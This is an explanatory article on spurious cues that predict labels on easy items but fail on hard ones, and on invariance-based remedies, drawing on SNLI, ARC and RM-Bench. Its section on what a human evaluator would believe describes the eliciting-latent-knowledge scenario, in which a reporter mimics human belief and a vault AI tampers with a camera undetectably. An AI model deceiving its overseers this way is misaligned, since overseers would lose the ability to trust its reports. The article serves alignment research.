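# Misleading cues that hold only on easy problems, and invariance theories of easy-to-hard transfer

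## Rules and cues that agree on easy items

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on hard items after training on labeled easy ones. An item is easy if people can label it reliably and hard if they can't. A model can get top marks on a test of easy items by learning either the rule or a cue, so its score doesn't show which one it learned. The rule is the relation between a problem's content and its correct answer, and it holds at every difficulty. A cue (also called a spurious feature or shortcut) is a feature such as length, topic or answer style that predicts the label on easy items but predicts it less well, not at all or in reverse on hard ones.

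### Why the labels run out

Anyone can check a grade-school sum, but PhD students and PhD holders can err on as many as 40% of specialized physics problems, even though the problems have objective answers (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*). Labels from these experts are also expensive.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that people can no longer reliably write challenging questions for the best language models and verify the answers. They note that a reader who could never certify a 50-page proof can often check whether one step follows from the step before it. This catches errors but doesn't justify labelling an answer "correct", because an answer that nobody has refuted may still be wrong. Formal verification reduces this problem, though someone still has to confirm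 that the formal statement is the one people meant.

OpenAI had this problem in October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical preprints by an internal AI model and withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the cause was a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 others. A person can confirm a sign error once someone points it out, but labeling the remaining 700-odd papers right or wrong takes far longer, even with machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs.

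(Note that "easy" here describes the labeling and not the solving. Factoring a large number may take enormous effort, but one multiplication checks the answer, so it counts as an easy item.)

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists two ways to train a model for tasks that people can't supervise well. Developers can split the task into pieces that people can supervise, or they can train on easier related tasks and trust that the performance carries over. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes the second approach as fine-tuning on a restricted set of high-confidence examples. On benchmarks, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data often works almost as well as training on hard data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is more doubtful about open-ended research. People can judge writing, for instance, so a model may write well because it was trained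 with direct feedback on similar tasks. Its skill would then not be evidence of transfer to tasks that people can't judge.

### Notation, and a running example

Let Y be the correct label, C the rule feature, S the cue and D the difficulty. For example, suppose each item shows a sum with a proposed total, such as 37 + 45 = 82, and the model must answer true or false. C is whether the proposed total equals the real one, and S is whether its last digit is right. D is the size of the smaller number, the measure that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses for a task of this form. Suppose also that the false totals in the easy items usually have a wrong last digit, while those in the hard items have a wrong digit somewhere in the middle. Checking the last digit then works well on the easy items but is useless on the hard ones.

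In symbols, P(Y | C) stays fixed as D changes, but P(Y | S) does not. The theory of invariant prediction requires P(Y | C) to stay fixed across environments, which are sets of data that each come from one fixed set of conditions. Anyone who picks a feature as C is assuming that P(Y | C) stays fixed, and that assumption can be false. For example, a formula that is accurate at low speeds but breaks down near the speed of light is a cue by this definition, even if it appears in textbooks.

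Published definitions differ. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition. In training, the spurious feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. By inference, the last-digit check would not qualify under the stricter definition, because C already determines the answer to a sum and S adds no information. A model could still rely on the last digit, so the looser definition is more useful for easy-to-hard questions.

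Researchers also need a proxy for difficulty, because they can only score a model on hard items if they have the answers. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest 25% of a dataset easy and the hardest 25% hard. Hase and colleagues use several proxies, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and question length.

### How cues fail

The label Y and the cue S are each coded as +1 or −1. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) describes a cue by ρ, the average of S times Y. At ρ = 1 the cue always agrees with the label, at 0 it agrees half the time, and at −1 it never agrees. A model that outputs the cue has an error rate of (1 − ρ)/2.

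The cue's correlation with the label can weaken on hard items. If a cue agrees with 95% of the easy labels (ρ = 0.9), a model that follows it errs on 5% of easy items. If ρ drops to 0 on the hard items, the same model errs on half of them. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls this spurious correlation, which it defines as attributes that are correlated in the training distribution but not in the test distribution.

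The link can also reverse, making ρ negative. Suppose that on easy questions the longer of two answers is usually right, because careful people write more, but on hard questions the longer answer is usually a mistake with padding around it. At ρ = −0.3, the cue-follower errs on 65% of hard items, which is worse than flipping a coin. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can move in opposite directions, and attributes this to features of this kind. Choosing the model with the best score on easy items may then mean choosing the worst one for hard items.

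The cue may instead take values that never occurred in training. *OoD-Bench* (2021) calls this diversity shift and distinguishes it from correlation shift, in which the training values recur but their relation to the label changes. Suppose the easy questions run from 5 to 20 words, and the answer to those above 12 words is usually "no". For a question of 200 words, the easy data give no estimate of P(Y | S), so the model's answer depends on how it extrapolates. If it keeps applying the 12-word threshold, it answers "no" to every hard question, and its accuracy equals the share of hard questions whose answer is "no". Some experiments create such a gap. When Hase and colleagues measure difficulty by question length, they put the cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles, so no hard question falls within the easy set's range of lengths.

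A model can also fail on hard items with no cue involved, if it has the right rule but can't execute it. For example, a model may know how to add but lose track of the carries in 20-digit sums. Work on agents that learn from reward makes a similar distinction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates agents that keep their capabilities in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal from agents that stop doing anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes capability an explicit condition for goal misgeneralization, so if the model couldn't achieve the intended goal in the test setting, the failure is one of capability.

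Accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures. On 400 hard sums, half true and half false, all with the correct last digit, a model that checks last digits answers "true" every time and gets the 200 false sums wrong. A model that knows how to add but gets lost and guesses will answer "true" about 200 times and make about 100 errors in each half. Both score about 50%. Counting the "true" answers distinguishes them without labels, but someone must already suspect that a model might be relying on the last digit.

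### A thousand easy items

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the labeled examples and adjusts the model to minimize its average error on them. That error depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so two models that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same average error, even if they rely on different features.

Suppose there are 1,000 easy sums, 500 true and 500 false. The rule matches all 1,000 labels. The last-digit check matches 950, because 50 of the false totals have the correct last digit and an error in an earlier one. A model that relies on the last-digit check scores 95% on the easy items and 50% on the hard ones, where the last digit is always right. Those 50 false totals are the only training items it gets wrong.

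In Li's model, 50 are enough if the rule feature always equals the label. Li analyzes logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with two inputs (the rule feature and the cue) and a penalty on large weights. Under that condition, training gives the cue a positive weight that is always smaller than the rule feature's, and the classifier makes no errors on new data however the cue behaves there.

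The rule feature that the model extracts may be noisy, perhaps because the model makes arithmetic mistakes. Suppose the feature agrees with the label on only 900 of the 1,000 items. The cue agrees on 950, so it is now the better predictor, and Li proves that the trained classifier then follows the cue on every input. On hard items where the cue is uninformative, the classifier errs 50% of the time, while the noisy rule would err 10% of the time.

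Whether the switch does any harm depends on data the trainer hasn't seen. Li runs a simulation with ρ = 0.8 for the cue in training and 0.55 for the corresponding quantity of the rule feature. By the error formula, a classifier that follows the cue errs on 65% of new items if ρ falls to −0.3, but on only 15% if ρ is 0.7. The rule errs on 22.5% in both cases, so following the cue is better where the cue holds up. This analysis assumes two binary features with independent noise, and Li warns against applying it to settings far from those assumptions.

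Suppose instead that the cue matches all 1,000 labels. The 50 informative items are gone, and a model's answers on the easy items can't show whether it follows the rule or the cue. New easy items from the same source don't help if the cue matches those too. Something other than the labels must determine which one the model learns.

Murali and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with images. Each image had two halves, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. The bottom half, which served as the rule feature, showed a coat or a dress. The top half, which served as the cue, showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in one version and an airplane or a car in the other. Airplanes and cars are harder for a network to tell apart than coats and dresses. The trained networks scored above 99% on held-out images in both versions. When the researchers blanked out the top half, accuracy fell to about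 51% for the networks trained with digits but stayed at about 99% for those trained with vehicles. The unfamiliarity of a blank half doesn't seem to explain the drop, since blanking had almost no effect in the vehicle version. So the networks relied on the cue when it was easier to learn than the rule, and this was almost undetectable from their scores on ordinary held-out images.

### What a human evaluator would believe

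One cue, what a human evaluator would believe, matches the labels on easy items more or less by construction. People pick items as easy because they can trust their own answers to them, so we should expect belief and truth to match on all 1,000 items in the training set.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault to protect a diamond, using a model that predicts what the camera will show. The developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault, because people can follow everything that happens in them. Two different reporters would answer the training questions correctly. The "direct translator" converts the prediction model's internal picture of the room into human terms.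 The "human simulator" computes what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Then a stronger AI finds a plan that swaps in a fake diamond, or tampers with the camera, in a way no viewer could detect. The direct translator now answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

In the notation above, C is where the diamond is and S is what the viewer concludes. Because the system searches for plans that look good on camera, viewers will tend to conclude that all is well whatever has happened. S then presumably fails in the same way as the last-digit check, since it takes nearly the same value on every hard item and so carries almost no information.

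Labeling mistakes make things worse, because the labels record what evaluators believe. If evaluators get 10 of the 1,000 training scenarios wrong, the human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so the simulator has the lower training error. But Christiano and colleagues stress that the concern remains even with perfect labels, because the two reporters then have identical loss and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

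In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human belief, political leaning and sentiment as features that may be more salient to a language model than truth, and they warn that a failure may go unnoticed when there are no labels to reveal it. Mallen and colleagues describe a related ambiguity for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. If the model answers truthfully throughout the probe's training data, the probe may learn to detect either the correct answer or merely what the model is about to output.

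Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would work, because the prediction model already has to represent what is going on, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. They present the human simulator as a worst-case counterexample and don't estimate how likely it is in practice.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports a relevant but extreme experiment. The researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for a fallible human. In the standard setup, the strong model recovered about 20% of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own potential, or about 80% with an added training term that favors confident answers. The researchers then appended the weak model's answer to each question, which made imitating the teacher trivial. Average recovery fell to 0.2%, or about 5% with the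 added term. But the weak model's labels contained errors, so imitating them also gave a lower training error than answering correctly would have. The result therefore leaves open what a strong model would do if its teacher were easy to imitate and always right.

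## Cues found in existing datasets and how they arise

A feature can match the labels without being part of the rule. Such a cue usually arises in one of three ways: the label produces it, something else produces both the cue and the label, or someone selects the items by a criterion that depends on both. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) draw a causal graph for each route and plant cues by all three to test a training method for suppressing them. The route matters for easy-to-hard generalization because two cues that look identical on easy items can behave quite differently on hard ones.

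### Three causal routes

In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable influences another. If the label Y generates the cue S, the graph is Y → S. Suppose an editor asks a writer for a false statement about a photo, and the writer adds "not" to a true one. The label "false" came first, and it led the writer to add "not".

If a common cause U produces both the label Y and the cue S, the graph is Y ← U → S, and U may be unrecorded. Suppose a strong language model and a weak one each write half the answers in a dataset, and only the strong one uses Markdown (the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type). The strong model is right more often, so Markdown predicts correctness, even though adding it to a wrong answer won't make the answer right.

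If selection creates the link between the label Y and the cue S, the graph is Y → D ← S, where D is the difficulty rating. The label and the cue may be unrelated in the full pool of items, but together they affect the rating, and the training set contains only items that raters called easy. Grunenwald and colleagues note that selection acts at the point of observation, so it changes which items enter the dataset but not the items themselves.

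### A cue made by difficulty ratings

Take a pool of 1,000 items in which the cue agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it carries no information. Raters call an item easy with probability 0.9 if the cue and the label agree, and with probability 0.3 if they don't. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) On average, the pool then splits like this:

| | Easy | Hard | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
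| Cue agrees with label | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Cue disagrees with label | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Share that agrees | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |

A model that follows the cue gets 25% of the easy items and 87.5% of the hard ones wrong. The average of cue times label, ρ, is 0 over the pool, 0.5 on the easy items and −0.75 on the hard ones.

Raters might well behave like this, because people tend to find a question easy when the obvious answer is right. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The obvious answer is 10 cents and the right one is 5 cents, so measuring difficulty by how many people answer correctly makes the question look harder than its arithmetic suggests. Item response theory estimates difficulty from test-takers' answers, so it would have the same problem if they follow the cue. If raters go by something unrelated,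 such as the school year in which a topic is taught, the two probabilities are equal and no cue appears.

More generally, let q be the share of the pool on which the cue agrees with the label, a the probability that raters call an agreeing item easy, and b the same probability for a disagreeing item. The cue then agrees with the label on a share qa / (qa + (1 − q)b) of the easy items. If a > b and q is neither 0 nor 1, this share is above q, and the corresponding share of the hard items is below q. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the cue reverses on hard items, agreeing with the label less than half the time, whenever q is under 87.5%. If q is 90%, the cue agrees with the label on about 96% of the easy items and 56% of the hard ones, so it is much weaker on hard items but still better than chance.

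Suppose someone receives only the 600 easy items, and the cue agrees with the label on 450 of them. They cannot tell from the labels and cue values alone that selection created the cue, because writers who matched the cue to the label three times in four would have produced the same figures. If those writers did the same on hard items, the cue would agree with the label on 75% of those too.

The Markdown example could also produce the same easy data, if the strong model is right on 75% of the easy questions and the weak one on 25%. Markdown would then agree with correctness 75% of the time, appearing on right answers and not on wrong ones. On hard questions where both models are right equally often, say 10% of the time, the agreement is 50%. The easy data are therefore compatible with 75%, 50% or 12.5% agreement on hard questions, and choosing among these requires knowing how people made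 the dataset.

### Counterfactual invariance

The three routes describe data, while *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proposes a requirement for models trained on such data, which is that their predictions should stay the same when only the cue changes. Let X(s) be the item as it would have been if the cue had the value s, with everything the cue doesn't influence unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the cue if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′. For example, if swapping "he" for "she" in a movie review changes a model's estimate of whether the reviewer liked the movie, the model isn't invariant to gender.

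Requiring invariance suits some cues better than others. An editor can usually strip the Markdown from an answer without changing what it claims. But changing the last digit in 37 + 45 = 82 to get 37 + 45 = 83 makes the sum false, so a model that judges whether the sum is correct should change its answer. It would therefore be wrong to require invariance to the last digit, even though checking only that digit is a shortcut.

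People rarely have both versions of an item, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that researchers can check on ordinary data. The right condition depends on the causal graph. If someone wrote the text to fit a given label, the predictions must be independent of the cue among items with the same label. For instance, a model should recognize contradictions with the word "no" as often as it recognizes other contradictions. If the text determines the label, and a common cause links the label to the cue, the predictions must be independent of the cue across all items.

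Using the wrong invariance check can penalize a good model. Suppose readers vote on whether book reviews are helpful, and fans of one series write long reviews and vote generously, though their reviews are no more informative than anyone else's. A model that judges only how informative a review is will correctly give long and short reviews the same distribution of scores. But among reviews voted helpful, the fans' long ones are less informative on average, because generous voters accept less informative reviews. The model therefore scores them lower and fails the check that compares reviews with the same label.

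These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model could predict "contradiction" too often when a short sentence contains "no" and too rarely when a long one does, and the two errors could cancel in the average.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, so the data follow the Y → S graph.

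To find out what traces this left, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it classified about 53% correctly, against about 35% for the same baseline. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise, so the extra accuracy must come from how the workers wrote the hypotheses.

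Workers wrote entailments by making the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a reason, and contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody" or by saying that everyone was asleep. Many of the original photos showed dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions also contributed to these cues, since the example of entailment that workers saw was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest signs of entailment.

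Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Every word comes from the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. No single word is very common, though, so the classifier relies on many small patterns in how the hypotheses are written.

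Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into items this classifier got right (Easy) and items it got wrong (Hard). "Hard" means hard for the classifier, since people can label both kinds. Three leading models of the time, trained on the full data with premises included, scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on Easy items and between 69.4% and 72.7% on Hard ones. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, where the weakest of the three scored 85% on Easy items and 56% on Hard ones.

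Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the workers' habits. The gap fits that reading, but it doesn't prove it. The Hard part consists of exactly those items on which the cue fails, and some of them may be difficult for ordinary reasons as well, such as a borderline choice between neutral and entailment. Moreover, a model that merely copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored 0% on the Hard part. Scores around 70% on a three-way choice mean that the models were also getting a good deal from the premise. (These models date from before today's large language models, so their scores are history and not a guide to what current systems do.)

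Gururangan and colleagues tried filtering the Easy items out of the training data and warn that this can create a new cue. If someone removes the contradictions that contain "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" are neutral or entailments, so the word now predicts that the label is not contradiction. This is the selection route again, but here the filter favors items on which the original cue fails. *HypoNLI* (2020) builds such a reversal on purpose. Its easy test subsets contain items whose labels agree with the pattern in the hypothesis, while its hard subsets contain items whose labels oppose it.

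Datasets other than SNLI also contain such cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites an earlier finding that hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten natural language inference datasets. It suggests that selection bias in preparing the data may be a source of the pattern, while Gururangan and colleagues point to writing habits. Both could affect the same dataset.

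Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and tested on hypotheses written by GPT-4. A word-counting classifier scored 64% on SNLI's test items and 82% on GPT-4's. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 72% and 88%. So the labels of GPT-4's hypotheses could be predicted from much the same cues as those of the crowd workers' hypotheses, and more reliably.

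### Science questions that a search engine gets wrong

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, is a set of 7,787 science questions from school tests, most with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, split the questions using two simple programs. The retrieval program searches a large collection of web text for each option together with the question, and picks the option with the best-matching sentence. The co-occurrence program picks the option whose words appear near the question's words most often relative to chance. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 form the Easy set.

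For example, the question of which property of air a barometer measures is in the Easy set because plenty of web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. The Challenge set includes a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options, and no web page in the collection has the kind of sentence the retrieval program needs.

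In this case the cue S is a program's answer, and the sorting criterion is whether S matches the correct label. This is the selection example with the probabilities pushed to 1 and 0. A question always goes into the Easy set if either program is right, and never does otherwise. Clark and colleagues report these test scores, in percent:

| Solver | Easy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, as used for the split | 74.5 | 1.0 |
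| Co-occurrence, as used for the split | 77.8 | 2.0 |
| Retrieval with a different text collection | 62.6 | 20.3 |
| DGEM, a neural network | 59.0 | 27.1 |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The retrieval program scores only 1.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because this set was built from questions it got wrong. The score is above zero only because the program gets partial credit for ties. On the two sets combined, it answers about half of the test questions correctly, which is twice the chance rate, so there's no reason to think that retrieval generally favors wrong answers on difficult science questions.

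The third row of the table supports this. Clark and colleagues ran the same retrieval method on a different collection of 14 million science sentences, and its Challenge score rose to 20.3%, slightly below chance. They attribute the remaining shortfall to wrong options that probably appear in similar sentences in both collections. So a cue closely related to the original carries almost no information on the Challenge set, but isn't strongly reversed.

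None of the other systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge questions. But most of them start by retrieving sentences with a simple search, so they partly share the failure used to select those questions. TableILP doesn't start this way, and its scores on the two sets differ by only 9 points, though both are low.

Judging by school grade, ARC-Challenge questions are no harder for people to label than ARC-Easy questions. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set, and third-grade questions make up 3.6% and 3.4%. A study that trains a model on ARC-Easy and tests it on ARC-Challenge therefore mostly tests transfer to questions on which two particular shortcuts fail. That may be useful, but it differs from testing transfer from questions that people can answer to questions that they can't.

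The near-chance scores are also out of date, since they come from 2018 systems, but the questions are still in use. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes the Challenge set as a test of commonsense and scientific reasoning.

### Style in reward models

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, then use its scores to train another language model or to pick that model's best output. If the better responses also tend to be longer or neater, the reward model may learn to score responses by length or neatness.

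Benchmarks for reward models can contain the same cue. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark builders often save money by having a stronger language model write the better response and a weaker one write the worse response. By inference, this is the common-cause route, with the choice of writer as U, because the writer affects both how good a response is and what it looks like.

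In RewardBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks, the preferred answer to a math prompt often has its final result in a typeset box, while the rejected one has it after the words "# Answer", according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). A reward model could use this cue to choose correctly without checking any of the math. The paper also describes scores on RewardBench as close to saturation, and a near-perfect score is hard to interpret when such a cue is available.

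Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate style from correctness. For its chat, code and math prompts, GPT-4o writes both the right and the wrong response. For chat, the researchers get GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and for code and math they sample many attempts and keep a correct one and a failed one. GPT-4o then rewrites each response so that it exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

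The right response has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the Easy comparisons, the same style in the Normal comparisons, and a less elaborate style in the Hard comparisons. "Hard" again describes the direction of the cue, not how hard the comparisons are for a person to label. A reward model that always prefers the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Padding the wrong sentence with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised its score to 4.66.

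Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are four from their top 20, with accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons, slightly worse than a coin flip. (The paper's abstract calls the 46.6% an average, but it is the Hard score.) It was right on only 28.4% of Hard math comparisons and 30.7% of Hard code comparisons. Of the top 20 models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and does best when the right response has the plainer style, so not every reward model acquires a preference for elaborate answers.

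These gaps are better evidence that a model relies on a cue than the SNLI gap is, because Liu and colleagues changed the style of the same responses instead of sorting existing items by whether a cue worked. This comes close to testing counterfactual invariance directly. A reward model that ignored style would give all three versions of a response the same score, so its Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies would be equal.

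The rewriting changes more than style, though. In the chat domain, correct responses average 351 tokens in the detailed plain version and 40 in the concise one, so the concise version must leave out a lot, and a reader might reasonably prefer the fuller answer. Even removing the Markdown cut the average correct math response from 720 tokens to 500. Missing content could therefore explain some of the gap between Easy and Hard, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the longer response in a Hard comparison is the wrong one.

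Having the reward model score correctness and verbosity separately does not reliably fix this. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron, which does so, and found that its correctness scores separated right responses from wrong ones regardless of length only in the safety domain, where the two responses differ a lot (one may refuse a dangerous request that the other fulfills). In math and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

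A reward model's preference for style can carry over to the language model trained on its scores. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on each. Higher Hard accuracy in the chat domain was associated with language models whose ratings depended less on length and Markdown. On math, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores and the trained models' performance correlated at 0.55 (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but weak evidence.

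The scores in the table date from October 2024 and shouldn't be taken to represent current reward models, but researchers were still using the test in 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods consistently raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons and lowered it on the Easy ones. This is expected if the models were using style, because removing a cue lowers accuracy wherever the cue was right. The paper's own method, which intervenes on individual neurons, mostly avoided the loss on Easy comparisons. A similar trade-off appeared on RewardBench, where two existing corrections for length often helped on pairs without the length cue and hurt on pairs with it.

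Conflicts between style and quality also occur outside constructed tests. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena Human Preference 140K, a collection of human choices between chatbot responses, and selects cases in which the human did not prefer the longer or more heavily formatted response. Because the cases were selected for this conflict, we can't use them to estimate how often it happens or whether it happens more on difficult prompts.

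### Length, difficulty and correctness

Length can be a cue that fails on hard items only if its relation to correctness changes with difficulty. Some datasets show how length varies with difficulty. In ARC, which Clark and colleagues divided by their own measure of difficulty, answer options average 4.9 words in the Challenge set and 3.7 in the Easy set, and the longest options have 39 and 26 words, respectively. But these averages combine right and wrong options, so they don't show whether longer options are more often right.

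In RM-Bench, wrong responses among the detailed plain-text chat responses average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the 351 for right ones. In math the averages are nearly the same, at 504 for wrong responses and 500 for right ones. Chat and math may differ because of how the wrong responses were produced. Inserting false claims into a chat response could easily lengthen it, whereas the wrong math responses are ordinary failed attempts. Whatever the cause, right and wrong chat responses differ in average length even in the Normal comparisons, which match the two responses in style.

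Putting the two halves together would take a set of questions at several levels of difficulty, with many right and wrong answers to each and the length of every answer. One could then see whether, say, the longer of two answers is right 70% of the time on grade-school questions and 40% of the time on graduate ones. The same would be worth knowing about the length of a model's written-out reasoning. A model may reason for longer because a problem is harder, and also get harder problems wrong more often, in which case difficulty is a common cause of both length and error. Comparing answers to the same question would remove that effect. (This is a proposed measurement, and the percentages are made up.)

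### Whether a model uses the cue

Whether a cue does harm depends on the model as well as the data. A cue could hold throughout a dataset without the model relying on it, as with the airplanes and cars in the two-part images that Murali and colleagues used. In another of their examples, the position of a white patch reveals the label. An ordinary network learns to use the patch, while a network that can't register positions is unaffected.

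Making a cue more common doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data with cues planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Accuracy was often lower with the higher share, but in some settings it was about the same, and in a few it was slightly higher.

Testing whether a model uses a cue requires changing the cue and seeing whether the answers change. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* by altering the lengths of the answer options, but not the questions, in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. One change raised the score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, from 60 to 89, and another lowered it to 36. The subject matter was no easier or harder, so this 53-point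 swing is strong evidence that the model's choices depended on option length. The swing may be a different size in larger or newer models.

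## Invariant prediction and what it needs from easy data

Changing a cue by hand, as Zhao and colleagues did with option length, shows whether a model relies on it, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Invariant prediction instead compares data from different environments, such as different textbooks, topics or difficulty levels. If long answers are right 90% of the time in one textbook and 70% in another, their length is probably not what makes them right.

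### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They let the inputs vary between environments in any way at all, but assume that some subset of them, X_A, determines the label in the same way everywhere:

Y = g(X_A, ε)

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of X_A. In linear causal models, the direct causes of Y form such a subset, as long as the differences between environments don't act directly on Y. Nobody needs to know what the differences are or which inputs they affect.

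The procedure tests every subset of the inputs. A subset fails if the label's relation to it differs between environments. The procedure returns only the inputs shared by all the subsets that pass. For example, Peters and colleagues describe a gene whose activity varied more in gene-knockout experiments than in ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only the second gene passed.

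The method is cautious because it keeps only the inputs shared by every subset that passes the invariance test. If all the environments are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no inputs.

### Two bands of easy items

Suppose there are two bands of 1,000 easy items each, and Band 2 is somewhat harder than Band 1, though people can still label it reliably. Half the labels in each band are "true", and the cue and the rule feature make their errors independently. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

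| Share of labels matched | Band 1 | Band 2 | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Rule feature | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the pooled easy data, the cue matches 1,800 of the 2,000 labels and the rule feature matches 1,600. ERM therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree, as in Li's analysis of a noisy rule feature. The resulting model scores 90% on easy items and 50% on hard ones.

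Comparing the bands shows that the cue's reliability changes. When the cue indicates "true", the label is "true" 95% of the time in Band 1 but only 85% of the time in Band 2. With 1,000 items per band, this gap is more than seven standard errors. With 50 items per band, it would be less than two and could easily be due to chance. The rule feature matches 80% of the labels in both bands, so it passes the invariance test, and a model that uses it alone gets 80% on hard items.

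The procedure of Peters and colleagues would not return the rule feature here, because it keeps only the inputs shared by every subset that passes. Half the labels in each band are "true", so the empty subset also passes, which leaves no shared inputs. A method that picks the most accurate invariant predictor doesn't have this problem.

### Invariant risk minimization

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed such a method, IRM, for inputs like images. Testing subsets of these inputs makes little sense because a single pixel can hardly be called a cause, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

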